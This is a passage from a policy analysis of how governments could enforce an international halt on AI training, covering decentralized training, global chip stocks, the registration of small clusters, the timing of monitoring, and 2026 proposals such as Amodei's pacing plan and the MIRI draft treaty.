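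Nobody knows how well these defenses would work against a group trying to sabotage a valuable run. Gauntlet rewards updates that lower the loss on sampled text, so an update that lowered the loss but also planted a hidden flaw might pass. Epoch AI thinks engineers can solve the problems of trust and unreliable hardware, and sees the supply of compute as the greater obstacle.

### Cost

According to Cruz, a server with eight B200s costs about $50 an hour to rent, which shuts almost everyone out of runs like Covenant's. One copy of Orion-100B ran on 16 A100s from different providers for about $20 an hour, and a single participant could join for $1.25 an hour. Taking part is cheaper this way, but the computing capacity costs more. Sixteen A100s have about the capacity of five H100s, so they cost around $4 an hour per H100-equivalent. The B200 server has the capacity of 18 H100s, so it costs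 less than $3 an hour per H100-equivalent.

Decentralized training could still save money if it used hardware that would otherwise sit idle. Cruz says that cloud companies sell interruptible time at discounts of up to 90%, which would suit a system that can keep training when machines drop out. Macrocosmos hasn't yet shown that Orion can train on such machines. Google's experiments with Decoupled DiLoCo showed that a run can absorb spare chips as they become available. With four times as many groups of chips for part of the run, training took 62% of the usual time. But a large company can collect its own idle chips this way, so the technique gives small owners no advantage.

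### Growth since 2020

In December 2025, Epoch AI found that the compute used in the largest decentralized runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year. Frontier training compute was growing fivefold a year. If both trends continued, decentralized runs would close the thousandfold gap with frontier runs in about five and a half years.

Epoch AI doubted that this would happen, mainly because of the number of chips required. It compared decentralized training with two earlier networks. The volunteer project Folding@home, which simulates proteins, peaked at 2.4 × 10^18 operations per second. That rate would yield about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, or less than half of that at a realistic utilization. Bitcoin mining equipment is worth about $30 billion, and the same money spent on AI hardware could support a training run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP, larger than any known today. But Bitcoin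 miners invested because the network pays them, and no decentralized AI project has shown that it can earn comparable sums.

From these comparisons, Epoch AI estimated that the largest networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold, enough to sustain the trend for three to six years. It concluded that decentralized training at frontier scale is technically feasible but unlikely this decade.

The starting point may have been lower than Epoch AI thought. Epoch AI estimated that the network behind Covenant-72B performed 9 × 10^17 useful operations per second, about 300 times fewer than a frontier data center. The figures that Lidin and colleagues later published imply about a tenth of that speed, which would make the data center closer to 4,000 times faster.

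Growth also seems to have slowed. The largest decentralized runs in Epoch AI's analysis used up to 6 × 10^23 FLOP, so growth of 20-fold a year would have led to a run of about 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2026. Covenant-72B used less than a twentieth of that. One year is too short to establish a new trend, and a single well-funded project could return growth to the old one. The frontier has also become easier to reach in one respect, since most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10^26 FLOP.

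### Results that would change the forecast

The most convincing sign of progress would be a completed run of at least 10^25 FLOP on hardware with many independent owners. That is about 20 times Covenant's compute and would bring decentralized training within a factor of ten of some frontier runs. The number of weights alone would be weak evidence, as Orion-100B shows. The model would also have to score about as well as recent models that companies trained with similar compute in a single data center.

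Researchers could measure the loss of quality much sooner by training the same model on the same data twice, once in one cluster and once as 64 or more copies that exchange updates over slow links. They could do this inside a single data center by limiting connection speeds, without recruiting participants. At 10^23 FLOP or more, the result would be far more informative than an extrapolation from eight copies. If the increase in compute needed to match the single-cluster run stayed below about twofold, the number of copies would no longer be a strong reason to doubt that decentralized training can scale. If it rose well above the 2.3-fold that Epoch AI's estimate implies for 64 copies, adding participants would soon stop being worthwhile.

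For owners of consumer hardware, the decisive test is completing a training run of a model with at least 100 billion weights, split among devices that each hold only a small part of it. Success would remove the memory limit that now keeps most people out of the largest runs. If such runs keep stopping early because of cost, or work only on rented data center chips, decentralized training will probably remain a way for a few dozen well-equipped groups to cooperate.

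Money may limit the size of decentralized training networks before any technical constraint does. A network that attracted tens of thousands of H100-equivalents for several months, and paid their owners more than they could earn by renting the chips out, would overturn Epoch AI's main reason for doubt. If the largest networks still have only a few hundred H100-equivalents at the end of 2027, better communication methods won't be enough to bring them to the frontier.

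## How many chips and sites a halt would have to cover

To enforce a halt, governments would have to register every cluster above the registration size and make sure that the chips they miss are too few to matter. Better algorithms make this harder by lowering the registration size. Low-communication training also makes it harder because small clusters can train a model together, so the total number of chips below the registration size matters too.

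A simple division gives an upper limit on the number of clusters:

most clusters possible = total stock of chips / registration size

The world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. That is enough for 1,500 clusters of 10,000 chips, 15,000 clusters of 1,000, 150,000 clusters of 100, or about 940,000 clusters of 16. If the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold in a year while the stock of chips grows 2.5-fold, the maximum number of clusters with enough compute for that ability rises 25-fold.

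The true numbers are far lower because a few companies keep huge numbers of chips in very large data centers, but nobody knows how much lower.

### Large clusters and the uncounted small ones

Epoch AI estimates that the five largest owners of AI chips, all American, raised their share of global AI compute from 63% in early 2024 to 71% by the end of 2025. It also reports that the capacity of the largest single data center has doubled about every seven months since August 2024, faster than the total stock of chips has grown. This growing concentration helps a government that starts a halt with the biggest sites.

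The other 29% comes to more than four million H100-equivalents. Some of the owners are well known, such as CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips and had about 850,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. But Epoch AI knows of no full breakdown for roughly a quarter of all Nvidia compute, or about two million H100-equivalents. Much of it probably belongs to smaller rental companies, of which there are at least dozens.

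Governments would have to watch more than the companies that build frontier models. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, and Epoch AI thinks most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI. Meta and Google, for example, use a lot of it to choose which posts and advertisements people see. A halt would have to cover these chips too, because their owners could switch them to training.

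Ownership figures also don't show how each company divides its chips among sites. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) provides the most systematic public evidence on that, with data on about 500 systems from company announcements, existing lists and web searches. It includes only systems that had at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading system when they began operating. In March 2025 the leader was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 chips, so the cutoff was about 2,000 H100s. By the paper's own estimate, the data cover only 10–20% of total capacity even above the cutoff.

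The cutoff rises as the largest cluster grows. If the largest had 700,000 H100-equivalents, the size of Amazon's site at New Carlisle, the same rule would leave out every cluster smaller than 7,000. The list is useful for studying the frontier, but a government couldn't use it to work out how many clusters of 1,000, 100 or 16 it would have to find. Nobody has published that count. Kryś and colleagues asked in July 2025 for an estimate of the computing power in small and medium clusters and in consumer graphics cards, but the ownership data still have that gap.

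When Scher and colleagues chart how quickly governments could register the world's chips, they make up for missing data on small clusters by assuming that cluster sizes follow a Pareto distribution, in which small clusters outnumber large ones by a regular ratio. They fit this distribution to the data from Pilz and colleagues, but most of the range that matters for a registration size of 16 lies below the systems in that data.

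To show how much depends on that ratio, the table divides 15 million H100-equivalents into clusters of 16 to one million, using two hypothetical distributions. In the concentrated case, the number of clusters above a given size is roughly proportional to 1/√size, so lowering the registration size tenfold covers about three times as many clusters. In the dispersed case, the number is roughly proportional to 1/size, so the same reduction covers about ten times as many.

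| Registration size (H100-equivalents) | Clusters to register, concentrated | Clusters to register, dispersed | H100-equivalents left out, concentrated | H100-equivalents left out, dispersed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 135 | 135 | 1.4 million | 8.7 million |
| 1,000 | 460 | 1,360 | 420,000 | 5.6 million |
| 100 | 1,500 | 13,600 | 90,000 | 2.5 million |
| 16 | 3,800 | 85,000 | None, by assumption | None, by assumption |

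The concentrated and dispersed cases have the same number of clusters above 10,000 chips, but the dispersed case has more than 20 times as many above 16 chips. A government therefore couldn't tell which case it faced by counting the large sites. It could tell by adding up the chips at those sites, which hold 90% of the total in the concentrated case and only 42% in the dispersed one. Outsiders can't do this sum yet because Epoch AI's records of individual data centers cover a minority of the world's chips. The five companies' 71% share suggests something closer to the concentrated case, although not all of their sites are large.

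Even in the concentrated case, a registration size of 100 would leave 90,000 H100-equivalents unregistered. That is the capacity of about 280 clusters of 325 H100-equivalents, each of which could reach the MIRI draft's training limit in 90 days. Nearly all of the owners would be using their chips for something other than such training, but a government would have no direct way to check.

### Why the number of missed chips matters more than the share

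A halt fails if the chips it doesn't cover can train a dangerous model, however many others are registered. The total stock of chips is growing fast. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the stock's 8-bit capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, and that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In the third quarter of 2026, the chip company Broadcom alone shipped Google-designed chips equal to about 2 million H100s. Sales growth has slowed from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but these are not statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

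If the stock of chips grows 2.5-fold a year from 15 million H100-equivalents and inspectors always miss 5% of it, the number they miss also grows 2.5-fold a year.

| Year | Total stock | Uncovered, if inspectors always miss 5% | Share they could miss without the uncovered stock growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 million | 750,000 | 5% |
| 1 | 37.5 million | 1.9 million | 2% |
| 2 | 94 million | 4.7 million | 0.8% |

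At the start, the uncovered chips could supply the compute for 23 frontier runs of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. A year later they could supply 58, even though the inspectors would still report finding 95% of the world's chips.

A 5% miss rate is not especially pessimistic. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into mainland China in 2024 and 2025, despite US efforts to stop them. That is 2–11% of the world total in January 2026. If China joined a treaty, its government could search for those chips itself, but it would also need to convince the United States that it had found them.

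Epoch AI's totals are uncertain as well. According to its *AI Chip Sales*, most of the estimates for particular chips could be wrong by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, and they leave out smaller chip designers. An error of even a few percent in the world total is as large as the stock that inspectors are looking for, so they couldn't work out how many chips were missing by subtracting the registered chips from such an estimate. They would need the manufacturers' own records.

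### What spreading a run does to enforcement

Low-communication training affects both finding a run and stopping it. In distributed training, governments would still know whom to contact, and each site would still be large. A registration threshold of 10,000 or even 1,000 chips could cover most such runs.

Decentralized training is a bigger problem for detection because there may be no company that sees the whole run. Rules based on training compute depend on somebody being able to add up the operations. If several cloud companies each supply part of the compute, they would have to share information to recognize that the parts belong together. Kryś and colleagues think customer checks and monitoring of computing jobs are developing too slowly to deal with this risk, though they are unsure how likely anyone is to attempt such a run.

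Stopping a decentralized run could be harder still. A government can stop an ordinary run by ordering the developer to end it or by cutting power to the data center. Some decentralized projects are trying to build networks with no central operator, which anyone can join without permission and which keep running when a participant leaves. Closing one site would then have little effect, and no single person could stop the run if ordered to. Kryś and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no training system was fully decentralized yet, but that several groups were working toward one.

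Publishing a model's weights spreads an ability but leaves governments some control, because people who want to run a large model for many users still need specialized chips, usually in a data center. If a network could both train and run models on its members' hardware, governments would lose that control too.

Kryś and colleagues expect export controls to remain more effective, because a decentralized training run needs as many chips as a centralized one. Large companies can also adopt any improvement that decentralized projects discover, and they can more easily afford the fast memory that accounts for nearly half the cost of some advanced chips. Kryś and colleagues suggest that export controls could focus more on that memory and on the equipment that connects chips inside a server.

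Export controls can keep chips out of countries that refuse to join a halt, but most of the world's AI compute is already in the United States. Governments in participating countries therefore need a register of chips and some way to find those missing from it. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) reports that modeling of training spread over many small clusters led MIRI to add a memory limit to its definition of a registrable cluster.

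### Finding small clusters

Scher and colleagues rate how well various methods would help a government find clusters of different sizes on its own territory. The table gives some of their ratings.

| Method | 10,000 H100-equivalents | 1,000 | 100 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and aircraft | Very useful | Somewhat useful | Not useful | Not useful |
| Mandatory reporting | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
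| Sales and supply-chain records | Very useful | Very useful | Somewhat useful | Somewhat useful |
| Inspections | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Somewhat useful |
| Whistleblowers | Somewhat useful | Somewhat useful | Somewhat useful | Somewhat useful |

These ratings are judgments, and no government has tried to round up its AI chips this way, but the pattern is plausible. Satellites stop being useful somewhere between 1,000 and 100 chips, while methods that rely on people and paperwork lose their usefulness more slowly. When one country is checking on another, Scher and colleagues rate whistleblowers and sales records as very useful at every size in the table. A government with a secret project won't report itself, so outsiders depend more on people who know about it.

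Small clusters would be much harder to monitor than large ones. Scher and colleagues expect governments to start monitoring clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day of a halt, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. They expect clusters between 16 and 100 to take until the second year. Their draft treaty gives countries only 120 days to register every cluster above 16, so by their own estimate many countries would miss the deadline. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year in the meantime, the registration threshold would need to be below two H100-equivalents by the time governments had finished registering clusters of 16.

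**Tracking new chips** is the safeguard weakened least as the number of sites grows, because the number of factories stays the same. Two or three plants probably make most AI chips, and two or three companies dominate the market for the fast memory those chips need. Under the draft, inspectors would follow each chip from the factory through sale to installation, and production would stop at any plant they couldn't monitor. If the stock of chips grew 2.5-fold a year, those made after tracking began would make up 60% of the world total after one year and 84% after two.

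Perfect tracking of new chips would stop the stock of uncovered chips from growing, but in the example the original 750,000 H100-equivalents would stay uncovered until they wore out. This is why Scher and colleagues want governments to search for existing chips too.

Tracking also has to continue after the chips leave the factory. Most smuggled chips appear to have reached China through companies that assemble servers or through smaller Asian cloud companies, according to Epoch AI. More sites mean more deliveries and resales for inspectors to follow. The draft deals with this partly by requiring 14 days' notice before registered chips move and by counting broken chips as working until inspectors certify their destruction. Countries would update their registers every 90 days, and the world's stock of chips currently grows by about a quarter in that time.

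Financial records can reveal chips that owners have failed to report. Scher and colleagues would collect several years of sales records from chip designers and from server makers such as Dell and Supermicro, then compare them with the register. This works best for big purchases. Few individuals could afford sixteen H100s, but more could afford one, which costs about $31,000. As the registration size falls, inspectors have to examine more transactions, and more of them look like ordinary business. The draft asks governments only to make reasonable efforts to monitor sales above one H100-equivalent. Scher and colleagues don't expect many loose chips to remain once countries have registered their clusters, but this is hard to check without a count.

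**Whistleblowers** become more valuable as sites multiply. Every site needs people to buy, install and repair its equipment, and any of them might report it. Suppose that each secret site has a 1% chance of exposure each year, independent of the others. The chance that all of them stay secret is:

chance of no exposure = 0.99^(number of sites)

If each site independently has a 1% chance of being exposed, the chance that none is exposed is 82% for 20 sites, 37% for 100 sites, and less than 0.01% for 1,000 sites. The 1% figure is invented, and exposure at one site would end the whole operation only if investigators could connect it to the others. Still, secrecy clearly gets harder as the number of sites grows. MIRI expects that a secret frontier-scale run would need tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting each one, and argues that nobody could guarantee that all the technicians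 would stay silent.

This protection is strongest for the largest runs. A run at the training limit in the MIRI draft needs far fewer sites, so far fewer people would know about it. Better algorithms also weaken the protection, because a given ability then takes less compute, and so fewer sites, staff and purchases. Decentralized training has the opposite effect, because spreading a run across more sites exposes it to more people.

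The work of inspection depends heavily on the number of sites. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, using about 1,400 cameras. A register of 135 large clusters would cover fewer sites than that. In the concentrated case, a register of every cluster above 16 chips would cover about five times as many sites as the agency monitors, and in the dispersed case about 120 times as many.

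Scher and colleagues would avoid most of that work by moving the chips. Owners of clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents would have to place them in larger monitored facilities. They would still own the chips and could use them remotely, much as cloud customers do now. In the dispersed case, the 5.6 million H100-equivalents in such clusters would fit into 560 facilities of 10,000 each. With the clusters already above 1,000, that makes about 1,900 sites to inspect instead of 85,000. Governments would still have to find all 85,000 clusters first, and they might have to build new data centers to hold the chips.

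The draft also lets the United States and China demand inspections of suspicious sites. Inspections are most useful when combined with the other methods, because inspectors can use a tip or a missing delivery to decide where to look. Random visits become less useful as the number of sites grows. A team that can visit 100 sites a year would reach most of 135 large clusters, but only about one in a thousand of 85,000 small ones.

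### When coverage would reach consumer hardware

The draft's registration size of 16 H100s equals about 80 high-end gaming graphics cards, since each card has about a fifth of an H100's capacity. If efficiency tripled each year, the registration size would fall to a single such card after about four years.

Governments would probably reach that point sooner, because the cards are improving as well. Pilz and colleagues cite a trend in which the 16-bit speed of AI chips rises about 1.38-fold a year. If gaming cards improved at the same rate, the two would meet after:

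years = log(80) / log(yearly efficiency gain × 1.38)

| Yearly efficiency gain | Years, if cards stay the same | Years, if cards improve 1.38-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.26x | 19 | 7.9 |
| 3x | 4.0 | 3.1 |
| 10x | 1.9 | 1.7 |

Better cards make little difference when algorithms improve quickly. They matter most at 1.26x, the low estimate for progress during a halt, where they cut the time by more than half. So a government that slowed algorithmic research would still have to think about consumer chips within a decade, unless it also limited their speed. The estimate is rough because gaming cards may not follow the trend for AI chips.

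One such card is far too slow to train a large model. The concern is that many owners could pool their cards, as they have done before for other purposes. The volunteer project Folding@home had about 280,000 graphics cards at its peak. Those volunteers had no reason to hide. A register that covered such people would have to include many households that had never trained a model.

Scher and colleagues list no method that is even somewhat useful for finding a single H100-equivalent, and their timetable lists the date for registering one as "Never". They write that monitoring consumer computers is "certainly not morally desirable" even if it would work. They set the registration threshold at 16 H100-equivalents partly so that hobbyists wouldn't break the rules by accident. Keeping home computers out of the register is also one of their main reasons for wanting to restrict research into better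 algorithms. They would rather limit the work of thousands or tens of thousands of specialists than let the threshold fall until inspectors had to look inside people's homes.

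## Whether to build monitoring early or wait

Scher and colleagues estimate that governments that started a halt with no monitoring in place would still be registering small clusters in its second year. They could avoid most of that delay by building the monitoring before deciding on a halt. But if they never wanted one, they would have spent money and intruded on chip owners for little benefit.

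Early monitoring is a kind of insurance. It pays if:

cost < p × q × L

p is the chance that governments will want a halt, q is how much waiting adds to the chance that the halt fails, and L is the loss if it fails. If p is 10% and q is 20 percentage points, early monitoring is worthwhile when L is more than 50 times the cost. The table shows the multiple for other values.

| | q = 5% | q = 20% | q = 50% |
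|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1% | 2,000 | 500 | 200 |
| p = 10% | 200 | 50 | 20 |
| p = 30% | 67 | 17 | 7 |

People can easily overstate q because it is the difference between two chances. If a halt would fail 70% of the time after a wait and 50% of the time after an early start, q is 20%. Someone who thinks a halt is hopeless should put q near zero, and so should someone who thinks governments could easily organize one at the last minute.

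Some parts of a monitoring system are cheap enough to pass this test even if they help very little. One way to check where chips are is to time their replies to servers at known locations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that setting up and running those servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. With p at 10%, checks that made a later halt only 0.1 percentage points less likely to fail would be worth that money if a failed halt cost the world more than $10 billion. Inspecting thousands of sites would cost far more, and some of the harms, such as lost privacy, are hard to express in dollars.

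### What the disagreements are about

Some critics mainly dispute p. Mueller thinks the danger is imaginary, and if it is, there is no good reason for a halt. David Sacks suggested in September that fears about AI were overblown and "becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*.

Monitoring could itself change p. When an interviewer asked Vice President JD Vance whether the United States would consider a pause if the risks became intolerable, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* treats this as a problem of verification. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) argues that investing in verification now can shape what is politically possible later.

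The simple rule leaves out the effect of early monitoring on the chance of a halt. Suppose early monitoring raised that chance from 10% to 12% and the halt's chance of success from 50% to 70%. The overall chance of a successful halt would rise from 5% to 8.4%, so monitoring would be worth building if L were at least about 29 times the cost, rather than the 50 times required by the simple rule. People who think a halt would be a mistake would count the increased chance of one as a reason not to build the monitoring.

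The disputes over efficiency gains, decentralized training and small clusters concern q. Pilz and colleagues' argument about head starts mostly concerns L, because a failed halt does less damage if the leading developers' models can defend against the followers' models. Long's objection to concentrated power concerns the cost. Barnett thinks the cost is small, but proposes much less than registering every cluster of 16 H100s.

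### The case for waiting

Many of the tools aren't ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, published in April 2026, rates twenty of them. The table gives examples.

| Readiness | Examples |
|---|---|
| Deployable now | Cloud companies' billing records, power monitoring, physical inspections, export controls |
| Needs engineering but no basic research | Chip registers, identity checks on cloud customers, software that checks a chip's location |
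| Needs research and lacks working prototypes | Counting operations on the chip, proving how a developer trained a model, remote off-switches |
| Speculative | Chips that start a large run only after several governments approve it |

The tools a treaty needs most are among the least mature. The H100 chip has a secure mode that might one day let a developer prove what it ran without revealing its code, but according to the paper this doesn't yet work for jobs that use several chips. Nvidia has suggested that a later generation will support such jobs. A government that waited might therefore get better checks without paying to develop them, and would avoid forcing a weak design on the whole industry.

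Acting early could also backfire. The same paper cites a game-theoretic model in which overly strict export controls speed up the growth of a rival's own chip industry. Countries that import chips would have a similar reason to look for other suppliers if a foreign government could switch their chips off. Chips become harder to track as more factories operate outside today's narrow supply chain.

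Governments will also know more later about how dangerous AI is. Suppose that after waiting a year, they would be certain whether they needed a halt. With p at 10%, they would save the whole cost in nine cases out of ten. If the year's delay made a halt five percentage points more likely to fail, waiting would be better unless L was more than 180 times the cost.

Limits written today might also be wrong, as Hooker's criticism suggests, though governments can count chips without setting any.

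Some supporters of a slowdown also think that immature technology matters less than people assume. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. They could read code, messages and records of computing jobs, and question employees. AI companies already keep most of these records, so the article argues that governments could begin without any new invention. If that is right, governments can wait longer before preparing to monitor the leading companies. Whole-lab inspection would do little to shorten the search for small clusters elsewhere.

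### What waiting would cost

Monitoring technology will mature only if people work on it, and few have. In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, Cankaya describes a workshop of about 40 people on verifying AI treaties and reports that the effort to build a research field was only beginning. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes a meeting in May where more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed how outsiders could get trustworthy evidence about AI systems without unrestricted access to them.

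Progress can be faster than expected, which gives governments a reason to keep their designs flexible. Cankaya, for example, has since reported underestimating how soon zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the data behind it, could be useful for this purpose. But chipmakers have little commercial reason to build checks strong enough to stop a hostile government, so those checks will probably arrive late unless governments order them.

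New chips also take years to replace old ones. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop chips that count their own operations, and that these chips would take another four years to become widespread. If governments ordered them in January 2027, they would be widespread sometime between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. If efficiency tripled each year, a run that now takes 325 H100s would fit on a single H100 by mid-2032.

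The chips could still be worth ordering, because a check inside every chip is the only kind of tool on the list that could reach small, scattered clusters without inspectors having to find them first. It would also take longer to arrive than any other part of the system, so waiting to start on it would do the most harm.

Meanwhile, companies would keep selling chips without the checks. If the world's stock keeps growing 2.5-fold a year and the new chips take 18 months to develop, an order in January 2027 would leave about 150 million H100-equivalents without the checks. An order a year later would leave about 370 million. Growth may well slow, but the older chips would keep working for years.

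Governments could add some checks to existing chips. H100s already count their own operations and have secure hardware that could support location checks. But Nvidia designed the counters for debugging, and an owner might be able to interfere with them through the chip's built-in software. The counters would be more useful for overseeing cooperative companies than for catching a determined cheater.

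While governments waited, researchers would also keep publishing training methods that nobody can recall.

The evidence about danger may also arrive later than expected. By the earlier calculation, a government that thinks L is 100 times the cost should wait if it expects a clear answer within a year. If the answer doesn't come, it might reason the same way for three more years, while the added chance of failure could grow from 5% to 20%. If it had known it would wait four years, it should have started monitoring immediately, because with a wait that long, early monitoring is worthwhile if L is at least 45 times the cost.

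Unprepared governments may also act more crudely. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, expects politicians to want to slow AI soon, and to use blunt measures if nobody has worked out better ones. They might close one or two companies or ban the release of new models. That would make a late response more damaging as well as more likely to fail.

The best arguments for waiting therefore apply to setting numerical limits and committing to one chip design. They are weak reasons to delay research, sales records or a register of large clusters, because governments could change or abandon these later.

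### What makes a later halt more likely to fail

If algorithms stopped improving while decentralized training kept getting better, a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 13,000 clusters of 16 H100s, assuming Epoch AI's estimate of the compute lost by merging copies holds for that many clusters. If algorithms kept improving but nobody could train over slow links, a single cluster of 16 H100s could do the equivalent run after 6.9 years of threefold annual gains, or 3.3 years of tenfold annual gains.

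Efficiency is therefore the greater threat to a halt aimed at today's frontier abilities, but decentralized training matters sooner for smaller runs. By the same estimate, about 42 clusters of 16 H100s could already reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP, while a single cluster would need 2.7 years of threefold annual efficiency gains. MIRI thinks that, with inspections and other methods, anyone running such a network would be highly unlikely to keep it secret, but that assumes the agreement is in force.

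The release of a dangerous model could do more damage than either trend. If the weights became public, 16 H100s might be enough to run the model immediately, without any training. Other developers could also distill it, and current rules typically count the compute for the new model but not for its teacher, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*.

But q includes only the failures that an earlier start would prevent. Registering chips doesn't stop a company from publishing a model or a thief from stealing one. It would help prevent these failures only if it allowed governments to halt training before the dangerous model existed, or if governments also imposed rules on release and security. Registration also wouldn't slow the improvement of algorithms unless governments restricted research too.

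Early monitoring would reduce the number of untracked chips. If inspectors always missed 5% of a stock that grew 2.5-fold a year, and algorithms became three times as efficient each year, then after three years the missed chips could train about 420 times as many models of a given ability as they can today. If governments had tracked every new chip from the start, the increase would be 27-fold, all of it from better algorithms.

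So released models are probably the biggest threat to a later halt, but the main reason to start monitoring chips early is the combination of better algorithms and untracked chips. Decentralized training adds less to q, except where the training limit is low. A government worried mainly about released models should spend first on security and rules for release, because a chip register would do little about them.

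### What the proposals of 2026 would build

On July 28, in a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", more than a thousand employees of AI companies asked the US government to support international work on technical and political tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, according to AI Frontiers. It comes close to recommending what the timing rule favors, preparing without committing to a halt. But it would create no power to halt AI until governments chose particular tools, and they could satisfy it with tools that work only at large companies.

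In reply, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, published Fist and Khan's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. "Low-regret" measures are worth taking even if the feared problem never occurs, so the case for them doesn't depend on a high estimate of p.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed more specific powers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but wants to slow it down. Frontier companies would have to assess the risks of new models, submit them to outside testing and give evaluators roughly the same access as employees. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that, under the proposal, the government could block a release or an internal training run that posed an unacceptable risk.

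Amodei would also make companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, which Lifland thinks would delay full automation by about two weeks if the company maintained it throughout. Both estimates are medians from a model with very wide uncertainty.

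The power to block training would let the US government stop a run at a known American company, which is a large part of what a halt needs. It would do almost nothing about a group with 325 H100s that no regulator had heard of. The parts of Amodei's plan closest to that problem concern exports. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists three bills that Amodei supports: Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. The Chip Security bill, as introduced in 2025, would require exported advanced chips to have a way of verifying their location. That would help governments find smuggled chips, but it wouldn't cover chips that never leave the United States.

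The AI Futures Project, which wants a faster and longer slowdown than Amodei does, would start by making companies show how they use their chips. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes regular reports that divide a company's compute among uses such as AI research, safety research and serving customers. Auditors would check that the chips they could see were doing what the company claimed, and that the company had no others. Lifland argues that almost any rule to slow AI depends on these checks, because without them a company could use hidden chips to break the rule.

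*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes in detail how such monitoring would work. Companies would log every computing job, including who started it, which chips it used and for how long. AI systems and people would then sort the jobs by whether they made AI more capable, and companies might publish the totals every two weeks. In one illustration, capabilities research takes 66% of a company's compute without a slowdown and 20% with one.

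Dean and Larsen concede that the basic version of their disclosures isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's total compute, a company with a million H100-equivalents could still misreport 60,000, almost enough for two training runs of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. The disclosures could therefore verify a large cut in research more easily than a complete ban on frontier training. They would also miss owners with few chips unless governments extended them far beyond the leading companies.

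Sacks rejects an approval system. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks would rely on product liability, which makes companies pay for harm their products cause. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits on frontier* (2026), Sacks also called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture, meaning that established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves.

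In the timing rule's terms, Sacks thinks p is low and the cost is high. The worry about regulatory capture is reasonable, because only large companies can easily afford auditors and long waits. A public register of chips would be harder to abuse in this way than a board that approves individual models. Liability might make developers more careful, but it doesn't create a way to stop anyone, and it deters little if the harm would exceed what a company could pay.

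The administration's actions are less one-sided than these objections suggest. Amodei credits the White House with setting up a hotline with China for reporting incidents and encouraging companies to admit outside evaluators. The November rule on chip exports applies to operations far smaller than the companies Amodei's plan covers, though only abroad.

The table compares how much stopping power each proposal would add if governments carried it out in full.

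| Proposal | At known large companies | Against small or scattered training |
|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | None until governments choose tools | None until governments choose tools |
| Amodei's November plan | High within the United States | Low, mainly through export controls |
| Verified compute disclosures | Moderate to high, if governments also set limits | Very low |
| Whole-lab inspection | High in both the United States and China | Low, through chipmakers' sales records |
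| Sacks's reliance on liability | None | None |
| MIRI draft treaty, for comparison | High | Moderate down to 16 H100s, very low below |

Most of the political effort in 2026 has gone into overseeing a few large companies. That makes sense for slowing frontier AI development, since those companies are likely to develop dangerous abilities first. But it would remove little of the extra risk of waiting to track small clusters. Even the stronger proposals may take time to pass. Democrats take control of Congress in January, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton he expects the administration to veto any AI regulation.

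### What would settle the timing question

The most useful thing to measure would be how long governments need to find small clusters. One country could test this by having an independent team secretly place test clusters in one region, then having inspectors try to register every cluster there above 16 H100s. If inspectors found nearly all of them within three months, starting late would do little harm, because if algorithmic efficiency triples each year, the compute needed for a given ability would fall only 1.3-fold in three months. If they needed two years, it would fall ninefold, and q would be much higher.

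A chipmaker could also build a small batch of chips that count their own operations and have expert teams attack them. If the design survived and was ready for production within 18 months, governments could delay a large order until they had stronger evidence of danger. If it needed four years of repairs, they would have to order early to have any chance of using it. A similar trial of location checks on chips already in use would show whether the $1 million estimate is realistic once owners try to cheat.

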